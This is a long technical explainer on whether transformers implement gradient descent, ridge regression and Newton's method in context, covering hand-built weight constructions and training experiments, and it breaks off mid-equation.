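# What transformers can be built to compute and what training makes them compute: the case of in-context regression

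## What does it mean to say that a transformer can implement a learning algorithm?

A transformer is a neural network that turns a sequence of inputs into a sequence of outputs. Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced it in 2017, and most large language models now use it. What a transformer computes depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while the network is in use. The network can still learn a new task from examples in its input, or prompt. Given the French words *maison* and *chat* with their English translations, followed by *chien*, a language model will usually continue with "dog". Researchers call this in-context learning.

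One proposed explanation is that the network runs a familiar learning algorithm, such as gradient descent, on the examples in the prompt as part of its ordinary computation from prompt to output. Several proofs support this idea by giving a construction, which is an explicit set of hand-chosen weights with which a transformer carries out the algorithm. A construction establishes expressivity, meaning what an architecture can compute for some choice of weights, but not whether training ever finds weights that do the same thing.

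### The parts of a transformer

The input arrives as tokens, the units of the sequence. In a language model these are words or pieces of words; in regression experiments they are vectors of numbers. A matrix $W_E$ converts each token $t_i$ into a longer vector, its embedding:

$$h_i^{(0)} = W_E\, t_i .$$

Attention moves information between positions. From the vector at position $i$ an attention head computes a query $q_i = W_Q h_i$, and from each position $j$ it computes a key $k_j = W_K h_j$ and a value $v_j = W_V h_j$. In the standard form, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out in detail, the head then takes a weighted average of the values:

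$$o_i = \frac{\sum_{j \le i} e^{s_{ij}}\, v_j}{\sum_{j \le i} e^{s_{ij}}}, \qquad \text{with scores } s_{ij} = \frac{q_i^\top k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} .$$

Here $d_k$ is the dimension of the key vectors. The softmax takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, so the coefficients of the values are positive and add up to one. A position whose key lines up with the query gets a large coefficient.

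Linear attention leaves the softmax out:

$$o_i = \sum_{j} (q_i^\top k_j)\, v_j .$$

Without the softmax, the coefficients can be negative and need not add up to one. Since queries, keys and values are all linear in the token vectors, the output is a cubic polynomial in them. That makes linear attention much easier to analyse, and it suits regression, where the gradient of a squared error is also a sum of products. But the resulting network differs from those in commercial language models. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) drops the softmax for its main construction. *Transformers as Statisticians* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) replaces it with a function that sets negative scores to zero and divides the rest by the sequence length.

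After attention comes a feed-forward block, which acts on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$ to every entry, multiplies by another matrix and adds the result back:

$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + W_2\, \sigma(W_1 h_i) .$$

An attention block and a feed-forward block together make up a layer. Attention, too, adds its output to the vector already there, so after $L$ layers the vector at position $i$ is a running total:

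$$h_i^{(L)} = h_i^{(0)} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left( \text{attention}_i^{(\ell)} + \text{feedforward}_i^{(\ell)} \right) .$$

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream and describes it as a channel through which the layers communicate. Information that one layer adds stays there until a later layer removes it. Someone who sets weights by hand can therefore keep the data in some entries of the vector and a partial estimate in others.

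### Regression in the prompt

Text is a poor place to find out which learning algorithm a network runs, because nobody knows the correct algorithm for continuing a list of translations. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, moved the question to a setting where the best answer is known. Their prompt is a sequence

$$P = (x_1, f(x_1), \ldots, x_k, f(x_k), x_{\text{query}}),$$

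in which $f$ is an unknown function, drawn afresh for every prompt from some class of functions, and the inputs come from a fixed distribution. The network has to predict $f(x_{\text{query}})$. By their definition, a model $M$ learns the class in context up to an error $\epsilon$ if

$$\mathbb{E}_P\left[ \ell\big(M(P), f(x_{\text{query}})\big) \right] \le \epsilon ,$$

where $\ell$ is a measure of error such as the squared difference. The condition concerns an average over prompts, so a model can meet it and still fail badly on rare ones. It also concerns predictions alone, whatever computation produced them.

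The same is true of the training objective. Writing $P^i$ for the first $i$ examples followed by the next input, Garg and colleagues chose weights $\theta$ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_P\left[ \frac{1}{k+1} \sum_{i=0}^{k} \ell\big(M_\theta(P^i), f(x_{i+1})\big) \right] .$$

Training thus covers prompts of every length up to the maximum. The objective does not favour one algorithm over another that predicts equally well.

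Their first experiment used linear functions, $f(x) = w^\top x$, in 20 dimensions, with the entries of $x$ and $w$ drawn from a standard normal distribution and no noise. They trained a 12-layer transformer with 9.5 million weights from scratch, on no text, for 500,000 steps of 64 prompts each, or 32 million different functions in total. They scaled the error so that always predicting zero gives an error of 1. The transformer's error was 0.02 with 20 examples, just enough to determine $w$ exactly, and 0.0006 with 40. Least squares, the best possible method here, has zero error from 20 examples on.

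The network was computing an answer from the prompt, not recalling a function memorised in training. Garg and colleagues calculated that even the best match among the 32 million weight vectors seen in training would leave an error of about 0.2, hundreds of times the network's error with 40 examples. They also tested prompts with fewer than 20 examples, where many linear functions fit the data and least squares, by convention, takes the one with the smallest weights. The way the network's prediction changed with the query lined up almost perfectly with that function.

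But the network had not learned an algorithm that matches least squares on every input. Tripling the size of all the inputs raised its error at 40 examples from 0.0006 to 0.58, while least squares would still have been exact.

The network is tiny by 2026 standards. The experiment matters because it started a line of research. It supplied the task, in-context regression, that most later proofs and experiments use, and it left open what computation the network performs.

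### Four textbook methods

The candidates for that computation all start from the average squared error of a weight vector $w$ on the $N$ examples in the prompt:

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (w^\top x_i - y_i)^2 .$$

Gradient descent starts from some guess, usually zero, and repeatedly moves it a small distance in the direction that lowers the error fastest. With a step size $\eta$,

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (w_t^\top x_i - y_i)\, x_i .$$

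Ordinary least squares goes straight to the minimum. If $X$ is the matrix whose rows are the inputs and $y$ the vector of outputs, then, provided the inverse exists,

$$\hat{w}_{\text{OLS}} = (X^\top X)^{-1} X^\top y .$$

Ridge regression adds a penalty on the squared size of the weights, which steadies the estimate when data are few or noisy:

$$\hat{w}_{\text{ridge}} = \arg\min_w\; L(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \lVert w \rVert_2^2 = (X^\top X + N\lambda I)^{-1} X^\top y .$$

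The lasso penalises absolute size instead, which sets many weights to exactly zero. It has no general closed formula, so in practice a computer finds it by iteration:

$$\hat{w}_{\text{lasso}} = \arg\min_w\; L(w) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_1 .$$

The one-dimensional examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) lie on the line $y = 2x$, so least squares returns $w = 2$. Gradient descent from zero with $\eta = 0.1$ gives 0.5 after one step and 0.875 after two. Each step closes a quarter of the remaining gap, so after fifty steps the result is 2 to several decimal places. Ridge regression and the lasso both give 1 with $\lambda = 2.5$, but with $\lambda = 5$ ridge gives 0.67 and the lasso gives 0. Different methods can agree on one dataset and disagree on the next, which makes it harder to identify a method from its answers.

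### Four claims in one sentence

"Transformers do gradient descent" can express four claims of very different strength, depending on which transformers and which weights are meant. Versions of the sentence are still in circulation. *Context Collapse* (2026), for example, states that "Transformers emulate gradient-based learning by internally performing updates analogous to gradient descent." Write $T_\theta(P)$ for the prediction of a transformer with weights $\theta$ on prompt $P$, and $A(P)$ for the algorithm's prediction.

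The expressivity claim is that some weights would do it:

$$\exists\, \theta \;\; \forall P \in \mathcal{P}: \quad |T_\theta(P) - A(P)| \le \varepsilon ,$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ is a stated set of prompts. The ridge regression theorem of Bai and colleagues has this form. Fix the penalty, the tolerance $\varepsilon$ and certain bounds on the data; then there is a transformer with at most three attention heads per layer that comes within $\varepsilon$ of ridge regression on every prompt inside the bounds. The order matters. The tolerance comes before the weights, and a stricter tolerance calls for more layers. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, are careful on this point: their proofs give the number of layers and hidden units that suffice to "implement (though not necessarily learn)" each algorithm.

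The training claim is about the weights that training on regression prompts actually reaches, the learned solution. Training starts from random weights, so if $\hat\theta(s)$ is where it ends up from the random start $s$, the claim is

$$\text{for most } s: \quad T_{\hat\theta(s)} \text{ carries out the steps of } A .$$

The trained weights need not match the hand-set ones exactly. Von Oswald and colleagues point out that in linear attention only certain products of the matrices affect the output, so many sets of weights perform the same computation. They claim that training finds weights equivalent to those in their own simple construction, but say it is unclear whether training finds weights like those in the more elaborate construction of Akyürek and colleagues.

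The behavioural claim is weaker than the training claim, because it concerns outputs only:

$$\mathbb{E}_{P \sim D}\left[ \big(T_{\hat\theta}(P) - A(P)\big)^2 \right] \text{ is small.}$$

Akyürek and colleagues call this quantity the squared prediction difference and note that it measures agreement regardless of which algorithm produced the output. The quantity also depends on $D$, the distribution of test prompts. If $D$ held only the two-point dataset above, a network that ran the lasso with $\lambda = 2.5$ would match ridge regression's predictions exactly.

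The last claim is that a language model trained to predict ordinary text learns from its prompt in this way. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, distinguish the hypothesis that this holds for *any* weights that result from pretraining on text and *any* well-defined task from the hypothesis that, for a given task, *there exist* suitable weights. The universal hypothesis is very demanding, since a single model that fails on a single task refutes it. Someone could reasonably hold the weaker view that some language models do something like gradient descent on some tasks. A proof about hand-set weights would not establish even this, because the view is about weights learned from text.

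### Why existence is not enough

The existence of weights that make a transformer run $A$ does not show that the trained network runs $A$. If $R(\theta)$ means that the network with weights $\theta$ runs $A$, then $\exists\, \theta\, R(\theta)$ does not determine whether $R(\hat\theta)$ holds for the particular weights $\hat\theta$ that training produces. Similarly, knowing that a radio can be tuned to a news station does not tell anyone which station it is tuned to.

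The existence of weights that implement an algorithm doesn't show that a trained transformer uses it, because such weights exist for many algorithms. Bai and colleagues prove that they exist for ridge regression with any penalty $\lambda \ge 0$ and for the lasso, and setting every weight to zero gives a transformer that always outputs zero. These methods give different predictions on most prompts, and a trained network outputs only one number for each prompt, so it can't be implementing all of them.

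We could conclude that a trained transformer runs the algorithm if we also knew that training reaches weights with the lowest possible error, or close to it, and that all such weights run the algorithm. A construction establishes neither claim, and the second can easily be false. For example, a single step of gradient descent predicts much worse than least squares on the noiseless task of Garg and colleagues, so a network large enough to approximate least squares can achieve lower error with other weights than with those that take the single step. Discussing theorems on what transformers can approximate, Zhao (2026) calls universality "a possibility result, not a training guarantee" in *From Approximation to Emergence*.

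The training claim does imply that suitable weights exist, since training cannot reach weights that run $A$ unless there are such weights. So a proof that no transformer of a given size can run $A$ would rule out the training claim for that size, and a construction removes that objection. If a trained transformer's answers match those of $A$ on test prompts, this supports the training claim but does not prove it, because another algorithm may give the same answers on those prompts. Success on regression prompts does not necessarily carry over to language models, because different training data and a different objective lead to different weights.

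What training produces was still an open question in 2026, even for simple regression. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) calls the experimental evidence that training yields gradient descent "still unclear", and offers a construction that computes the least-squares answer directly. A related paper from November, *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026), gives a new construction of this kind and a numerical example in which a trained transformer uses it. That transformer was trained to output the least-squares estimate itself, with a penalty on the absolute size of its weights.

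## How are weights set by hand to run gradient descent or ridge regression?

A learning algorithm for regression keeps a weight vector $w$ and updates it as it processes the data. A transformer has no such variable. Its own weights stay fixed, and only the residual stream, which holds one vector per position, changes from layer to layer. A transformer built to run gradient descent must therefore store $w$ in those vectors or do without it.

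The two best-known constructions appeared within weeks of each other in late 2022. Von Oswald and colleagues build a network that edits the data instead of storing $w$, and one attention layer is enough for a gradient step. Akyürek and colleagues write $w$ into the residual stream and update it with a small set of operations, each of which takes a layer. Their construction needs more layers, but it stays closer to the standard architecture and can also compute ridge regression.

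### Gradient descent without a weight vector

Suppose gradient descent starts from $w_0$, and let $\Delta w$ be the change that one step makes to the weights. The average squared error after the step can take two forms:

$$L(w_0 + \Delta w) = \frac{1}{2N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big( (w_0 + \Delta w)^\top x_i - y_i \big)^2 = \frac{1}{2N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big( w_0^\top x_i - (y_i - \Delta w^\top x_i) \big)^2 .$$

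The first form updates the weights, while the second keeps them at $w_0$ and subtracts $\Delta w^\top x_i$ from each target $y_i$. Since the two forms are equal, a network can take a gradient step by changing only the targets. When $w_0 = 0$, the new target is the residual, the part of $y_i$ that the updated weights do not predict.

By the formula for a gradient step with step size $\eta$, the amount to subtract at position $j$ is

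$$\Delta w^\top x_j = \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (y_i - w_0^\top x_i)\,(x_i^\top x_j) .$$

Each term multiplies a number from example $i$ by the dot product of two inputs. Linear attention computes sums of this form, with the number as the value and the two inputs as the key and query.

What remains is to choose the matrices. Von Oswald and colleagues put each example into one token, $e_i = (x_i, y_i)$, and the query into the token $(x_{\text{query}}, -w_0^\top x_{\text{query}})$. For a single output, their matrices are

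$$W_K = W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ w_0^\top & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P = \frac{\eta}{N} I .$$

The projection matrix $P$ multiplies the head's output before the layer adds it to the residual stream. The key and query matrices keep the input and discard the target. The value matrix turns example $i$ into its prediction error, $w_0^\top x_i - y_i$. Putting these together, the layer leaves the input part of every token alone and changes only the last entry:

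$$y_j \;\leftarrow\; y_j + \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (w_0^\top x_i - y_i)\,(x_i^\top x_j) \;=\; y_j - \Delta w^\top x_j .$$

The last entry at the query position becomes $-(w_0 + \Delta w)^\top x_{\text{query}}$, the negative of the prediction after one gradient step. Multiplying it by $-1$ gives the prediction and completes the proof.

Suppose dataset A has two examples, $x_1 = (1,0)$ with $y_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = (0,1)$ with $y_2 = -1$, and the query is $(1,0)$. Let $w_0 = 0$ and $\eta = 1$. The dot products of the query with the two inputs are 1 and 0, and the values are $-2$ and $1$, so the layer's attention sum is $-2$. The projection divides this by $N = 2$ to give $-1$, and changing the sign gives a prediction of 1. One step of ordinary gradient descent gives the weights $(1, -0.5)$, which also predict 1 at $(1,0)$.

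The layer also changes the examples' targets from 2 and $-1$ to 1 and $-0.5$, which are the residuals under the new weights. A second layer with the same matrices therefore takes a second step, which moves the prediction to 1.5, and a third moves it to 1.75. More layers bring it closer to 2, the least-squares answer. In general, $K$ stacked layers perform $K$ steps of gradient descent.

The sum runs over the $N$ examples only, so the query token must not supply a key or a value. Including the query token would make no difference in the first layer if $w_0 = 0$, since its value is then zero, but it would matter in later layers. On dataset A, its contribution in the second layer would cancel the step, and the prediction would stay at 1.

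Von Oswald and colleagues also extend the construction to nonlinear functions. A feed-forward block placed before the attention layer can replace each input $x_i$ with a nonlinear transformation $m(x_i)$. The attention layer then takes a gradient step on $\frac{1}{2N}\sum_i (w^\top m(x_i) - y_i)^2$, so the fitted model is linear in $m(x_i)$ rather than in $x_i$.

### Four operations that each fit in a layer

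Akyürek and colleagues use a less convenient prompt, in which inputs and targets alternate as separate tokens, $(0, x_i)$ and $(y_i, 0, \ldots, 0)$. Their transformer is a standard decoder with softmax attention and feed-forward blocks, in which each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. It also has layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries from each entry and divides the result by their standard deviation.

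Instead of designing one layer for one algorithm, they define four operations and show that a single layer can carry out each of them:

- **mov** copies some entries of the vector at one position to a later position;
- **aff** multiplies two blocks of entries at the same position by fixed matrices and adds the results, plus a constant;
- **mul** treats two blocks as matrices and multiplies them;
- **div** divides a block by the absolute value of another entry.

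Gradient descent and ridge regression can then be written as short programs that use these operations. The proofs in Akyürek and colleagues' appendix mostly show how to build each operation from transformer components that were not designed for it.

Copying relies on attention and position codes, which are fixed vectors added to the embeddings. To copy from position $i-1$ to position $i$, the construction gives every position $j$ its own unit vector as a key, and gives position $i$ a query equal to the key of position $i-1$ times a large number. The score is then very large at $i-1$ and zero elsewhere, so the softmax puts nearly all the weight on position $i-1$.

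Multiplication is harder, because a feed-forward block only applies a fixed curve to each entry. The curve here is GeLU, a smooth function that many transformers use. Near zero it is approximately $x/2 + x^2/\sqrt{2\pi}$, and the squared term is enough to recover a product:

$$\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\, \big[ \text{GeLU}(a+b) - \text{GeLU}(a) - \text{GeLU}(b) \big] \approx ab .$$

For $a = b = 0.1$, the left side is 0.0099 and the true product is 0.01. The approximation improves for smaller numbers, so the construction shrinks the inputs before applying the curve and enlarges the result afterwards.

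The aff operation has the reverse problem, because GeLU's curve distorts its result. GeLU is almost a straight line for large inputs, so the construction adds a large constant before applying GeLU and subtracts it afterwards.

To divide, the construction controls the standard deviation that layer normalisation divides by. If a vector contains the entries $Rc$ and roughly $-Rc$, with $R$ so large that the other entries are negligible in comparison, the standard deviation is almost exactly proportional to $|c|$. Normalising the vector then divides all its other entries by $|c|$, up to a known factor.

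### The gradient step as a program

With these operations, Akyürek and colleagues implement a step on one example at a time, with a ridge penalty $\lambda$ and a step size $\alpha$:

$$w' = w - 2\alpha \big[ (w^\top x_i - y_i)\, x_i + \lambda w \big] .$$

First, mov brings $x_i$ to the position that holds $y_i$. An aff operation computes $w^\top x_i$, using the initial $w$ stored in the layer's matrices, and another subtracts $y_i$ to give the error. Then mul multiplies $x_i$ by that error. Three more aff operations write $w$ into the residual stream, apply the penalty and form $w'$. Finally, mov carries $w'$ to the query position and mul computes the prediction $w'^\top x_{\text{query}}$.

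That makes nine operations, whatever the input dimension $d$, so the number of layers is constant. The network never stores anything larger than a few vectors of length $d$, so the width is of order $d$. To update on another example, the network repeats the procedure on the $w'$ now in the residual stream. A full pass over $n$ examples takes a number of layers proportional to $n$. The width grows only to order $n + d$, because each repetition can overwrite the scratch space of the one before.

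The two papers use different algorithms, though both call them gradient descent. One layer of the von Oswald construction uses all the examples at once, while the Akyürek construction goes through them one at a time. On dataset A, with no penalty and $2\alpha = 1$, the first example changes the weights from zero to $(2, 0)$ and the second changes them to $(2, -1)$. A single pass therefore predicts 2, whereas the single step on both examples predicted 1.

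### Ridge regression without inverting a matrix

Gradient descent only ever multiplies and adds. The closed formula for ridge regression, $(X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top y$, contains the inverse of a matrix, and none of the four operations inverts one. Akyürek and colleagues get round this with the Sherman–Morrison formula, published in 1950, which updates a known inverse when the matrix changes by the product of a column and a row:

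$$(A + uv^\top)^{-1} = A^{-1} - \frac{A^{-1} u v^\top A^{-1}}{1 + v^\top A^{-1} u} .$$

The matrix in ridge regression has this structure, since $X^\top X$ is the sum of the products $x_i x_i^\top$. The network can start with $\lambda I$, whose inverse is $I/\lambda$, and add the examples one at a time with $u = v = x_i$. Each update consists of multiplications, one subtraction and one division by a number. That number is always positive here, so div's use of the absolute value does not change the result.

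For dataset A with $\lambda = 1$, the first inverse is the identity. The example $x_1 = (1,0)$ turns it into

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1/2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{and } x_2 = (0,1) \text{ turns that into } \begin{pmatrix} 1/2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1/2 \end{pmatrix} .$$

Multiplying by $X^\top y = (2, -1)$ gives the weights $(1, -0.5)$ and a prediction of 1.

The program for one example has fourteen operations, so the depth per example is again constant. The width is now of order $d^2$, because one position has to hold a whole $d \times d$ matrix. In the 20-dimensional task of Garg and colleagues, each stored matrix has 400 entries. The theorem covers only one update, starting from $I/\lambda$. The number of layers needed grows in proportion to the number of examples.

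### Two datasets, four methods

On dataset A, ridge regression and the single gradient step on both examples each predict 1. They also arrive at the same weights, so they would agree on every other query too, and nobody could tell from a network's answers with this dataset which of the two it was running.

Dataset B differs from A only in its second example, where $x_2$ becomes $(1,1)$ and $y_2$ becomes 1. The weights $(2, -1)$ still fit both examples perfectly. The predictions at $(1,0)$ are now as follows.

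| Method | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step on both examples, $\eta = 1$ | 1 | 1.5 |
| Ridge regression, penalty 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient descent, one example at a time, $2\alpha = 1$ | 2 | 1 |
| Least squares | 2 | 2 |

(The penalty follows the convention of Akyürek and colleagues, who add $\lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$ to the sum of the squared errors. With the averaged error of the previous section, the same ridge regression has $\lambda = 1/2$.)

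On dataset B, ridge regression and the gradient step that uses both examples give different answers, but ridge regression now gives the same answer as the example-by-example method. On dataset A, the example-by-example method gave the same answer as least squares. Telling all four methods apart therefore requires both datasets.

The pattern arises because one gradient step from zero multiplies $X^\top y$ by the number $\eta/N$, whereas ridge regression and least squares multiply it by a matrix that depends on $X^\top X$. In dataset A the inputs are perpendicular and of length 1, so $X^\top X$ is the identity. Both matrices are then multiples of the identity, so the three solutions can differ only in scale, and a suitable step size or penalty removes that difference. In dataset B the inputs overlap. Least squares and ridge regression correct for this in different ways, but a single gradient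 step does not.

The usual test prompts draw their inputs independently with equal variance in every direction. As the number of examples grows well beyond the number of dimensions, $X^\top X$ approaches $N$ times the identity, and a gradient step with $\eta = 1$ approaches least squares. The methods are easier to tell apart on prompts with few examples, or with inputs that vary much more in some directions than in others.

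### What the theorems assume

Both constructions are existence proofs, and each holds for a particular kind of network and prompt.

The von Oswald construction needs $x_i$ and $y_i$ in the same token, but neither language nor the prompts of Garg and colleagues come in that form. Von Oswald and colleagues prove that an extra attention layer can pair them if the tokens carry position codes. Each input token overwrites its own code with the target from the next token. This moves information backwards from $y_i$ to $x_i$, which is impossible in a model whose tokens cannot attend to later ones. Such a model would have to copy $x_i$ forward to $y_i$.

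Their construction also leaves out the softmax, and they describe this as their only departure from the standard layer. With a softmax and the dot products as scores, the two targets of dataset A would get coefficients of 0.73 and 0.27, and the head would return their weighted average, 1.19, instead of 1. The answer would also no longer be linear in the query. A softmax layer can still perform one step of kernel gradient descent, in which a nonlinear measure of similarity replaces the dot product. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) gives weights that do this for classification tasks, and they are nearly the same as the ones above: the identity on the inputs for keys and queries, and the identity on the labels for values, each times a constant. Because the softmax divides by a sum over the prompt, the effective step size varies with the examples.

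The weights also depend on the number of examples, because the projection matrix contains $1/N$, so the same network takes too large a step on a longer prompt. If every example in dataset A appeared twice, gradient descent with $\eta = 1$ would still predict 1, but a network built for two examples would predict 2. This limits comparisons with the network of Garg and colleagues, which has to predict after every prefix of the prompt.

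The Akyürek construction keeps the softmax and the separate tokens, but it is less precise than the von Oswald layer, which reproduces the gradient step exactly apart from rounding. The four operations in the Akyürek construction are approximations that become accurate only as certain constants become very large. Akyürek and colleagues say that they can make each one "as precise as desired (or allowed by system precision)", but system precision can be a real limit. In the standard 16-bit number format, neighbouring values just below 1,000 are half a unit apart, so adding 990 to 0.3 and subtracting it again gives 0.5. How large the constants must be also depends on how large the data can get, so the result is best read as applying to inputs within some fixed range, like the later theorems of Bai and colleagues, which state their bounds explicitly.

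In both cases the network's depth fixes the number of steps. A network with five layers of the von Oswald type takes five steps on every prompt, whether or not gradient descent has converged.

The sizes are upper bounds, so a smaller transformer may also be enough. They apply to implementing an algorithm and don't show that a transformer would learn it in training. Akyürek and colleagues repeat this caveat when they turn from proofs to experiments, warning that trained "in-context learners might implement other learning algorithms".

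### Later constructions

Since 2022 researchers have written many more algorithms into transformer weights, often with fewer layers or less width.

Several of them use Newton's iteration, a way of inverting a matrix with multiplication and subtraction alone. To invert $S = X^\top X$, it starts from a rough guess $M_0$ and repeats

$$M_{k+1} = 2M_k - M_k S M_k .$$

With the number 2 in place of a matrix and a starting guess of 0.25, this gives 0.375, 0.469 and 0.498, which approach the exact inverse, 0.5. The relative error squares at every step, from 1/2 to 1/4 to 1/16, whereas gradient descent multiplies its error by a roughly constant factor. Newton's advantage is larger when the data are ill-conditioned, meaning that the largest eigenvalue of $S$ is many times the smallest. The number of gradient steps grows in proportion to that ratio, while the number of Newton steps grows only with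 its logarithm.

*Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proves that a transformer with $k + 8$ layers can run $k$ Newton iterations. Three of the layers prepare the starting guess and five read out the prediction. The construction builds on the mov, mul and aff operations but needs a width of only order $d$, while the Sherman–Morrison construction needs order $d^2$. It needs less width because it never stores the matrix $M_k$ itself. Each position $t$ in the prompt instead holds the vector $M_k x_t$ next to $x_t$. The proof lets every position attend to every other and replaces the softmax with a function that sets negative scores to zero.

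Giannou, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?*, implement one Newton iteration with two linear attention layers with two heads each and a width of $4d$. An earlier construction by some of the same researchers took thirteen layers per iteration. They also construct a network for logistic regression, which estimates the probability that an input belongs to one of two classes and has no closed-form solution. To reach an error of $\epsilon$, this network needs only about $\log\log(1/\epsilon)$ layers, but its width grows as $1/\epsilon^8$. Reducing the error tenfold multiplies the width by a hundred million, so the network is possible in principle but too wide to build at high accuracy.

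*Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) uses softmax attention to perform logistic regression. Each layer takes one gradient step and divides the gradient by the current loss.

For a single input variable, least squares does not need iteration at all. With $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ for the averages, $V$ for the variance of the inputs and $C$ for their covariance with the targets, the prediction at a new point $u$ is

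$$\hat{y}(u) = \bar{y} + \frac{C}{V}\,(u - \bar{x}) .$$

*In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (Hagiwara, 2026) gives a construction that evaluates this formula with two layers of linear attention, two heads per layer and four-entry vectors. The first layer computes the averages and subtracts them from the data. The second computes $C$ and $V$, and layer normalisation performs the division, an idea from Akyürek and colleagues. A mask keeps the query out of the averages. An earlier paper, *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (July 2026), had no mask, so it assumed a prompt so long that including the query made little difference. The division again requires a very large constant, which, as Hagiwara points out, forces the weights to be either close to zero or extremely large.

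The most ambitious of these constructions trains a neural network on the examples in the prompt. *In-Context Deep Learning via Transformer Models* (Wu, Su and colleagues, 2025) shows that a transformer with $(2N+4)L$ layers can approximate $L$ steps of gradient descent on an $N$-layer network. For each step, $N$ transformer layers compute the smaller network's forward pass, and another $N$ backpropagate the derivatives. A hundred steps on a three-layer network would therefore take a thousand transformer layers. A version for softmax attention needs $4L$ layers. In experiments with networks of three, four and six layers, in-context predictions were as good as those of directly trained networks, although Wu and colleagues add that their trained transformers "do not always achieve the theoretical construction".

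## Does training a single attention layer find the hand-set weights?

Training does find the hand-set weights in the smallest of these networks. Von Oswald and colleagues trained one layer of linear attention on regression prompts and, after a simple rescaling, got almost exactly the weights they had constructed by hand. Researchers proved in 2023 that weights of this kind give such a layer the lowest possible training error, and that gradient-based training reaches them from a suitable starting point. No other result connects a construction to a learned solution so closely. It is less clear how much we can conclude about gradient descent in particular, because a single linear layer can do little else that is useful.

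### The experiment

Each prompt held ten examples with ten-dimensional inputs. Von Oswald and colleagues drew the inputs uniformly from the range −1 to 1 and the true weight vector from a standard normal distribution, and added no noise. Each input shared a token with its target, as the construction requires, and the query token had a zero in place of the target. They trained the layer to reduce only the error at the query, using Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, on batches of 2,048 new prompts, starting from weights very close to zero.

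The trained layer was compared with the constructed layer, which takes one gradient step from $w = 0$. The construction doesn't fix the step size, so it was chosen by searching for the value with the lowest average error over 10,000 prompts. The trained layer ended with the same error as this tuned gradient step.

That error is high. In this setting the best single step removes only about half of the error left by always predicting zero, whereas least squares recovers the true weights exactly from ten noiseless examples. The high error makes the match between the two layers more informative, because any two accurate methods will agree just by being close to the truth, while these two layers were both far from it by the same amount.

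The trained and hand-set layers also erred in the same direction. For a fixed set of examples, the prediction is linear in the query, so its sensitivity $\partial \hat{y} / \partial x_{\text{query}}$ is the weight vector that the layer has in effect fitted to those examples. Von Oswald and colleagues computed this vector for both layers on 10,000 validation prompts. By the end of training, the cosine similarity between the two vectors was close to 1 and the distance between them was close to 0. The distance matters because cosine similarity ignores length. For example, the weights $(1, -0.5)$ and $(2, -1)$ have a cosine similarity of 1, but the second predicts values twice as large.

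The agreement held on prompts unlike those in training. When von Oswald and colleagues rescaled the inputs or the true weights, or drew the inputs from normal, exponential and Laplace distributions, the layer and the gradient step still had almost the same error. Both errors were often large, because a step size tuned for inputs between −1 and 1 is too large for bigger ones. Applying the update repeatedly made both diverge, but with each update scaled down to 0.75 of its size, both improved steadily for 50 steps.

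### Comparing the weights themselves

All of these tests compare outputs. In a layer this small, we can also compare weights directly, but only the two products that affect the output, $W_K^\top W_Q$ and $P W_V$. Multiplying one product by a nonzero number and dividing the other by the same number leaves the output unchanged, so the comparison has to allow for that rescaling.

Von Oswald and colleagues therefore divided the trained $W_K^\top W_Q$ by the average of its diagonal entries and multiplied $P W_V$ by the same average. The two products then looked like those in the construction. The first was close to the identity matrix with its last diagonal entry set to zero, and the second had a single large entry, in the bottom right corner.

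They then averaged the trained and constructed products and used the result as the weights of a third layer, which had the same error as the other two. This is a meaningful test because averaging two good networks often gives a bad one. For example, suppose a network multiplies its input by $ab$. The weights $a = 2$, $b = 1/2$ and the weights $a = -2$, $b = -1/2$ both leave the input unchanged, but averaging them gives $a = b = 0$, so the averaged network always outputs zero.

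Training didn't reach the construction under all conditions. When von Oswald and colleagues trained on a fixed set of 128 prompts instead of new ones at every step, the layer did not match gradient descent. With more than about 2,000 prompts, the match became almost perfect. Training was also sometimes slow. With some random starts, the error stayed almost flat for a long time before it dropped suddenly, and adding a second attention head removed these delays.

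### Why the weights match

The match follows from what the layer can compute. Three averages over the examples are enough to describe it:

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N x_i x_i^\top, \qquad b = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N y_i x_i, \qquad r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N y_i^2 .$$

The prediction is the last entry of the output, and the query token ends in a zero. As Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, point out, this means that only the last row of $P W_V$ and the first $d$ columns of $W_K^\top W_Q$ affect the prediction. Call that row $(u^\top, c)$, and let the columns consist of a square matrix $A$ above a row $v^\top$. Then

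$$\hat{y} = \begin{pmatrix} u^\top & c \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} S & b \\ b^\top & r \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} A \\ v^\top \end{pmatrix} x_{\text{query}} ,$$

which multiplies out to

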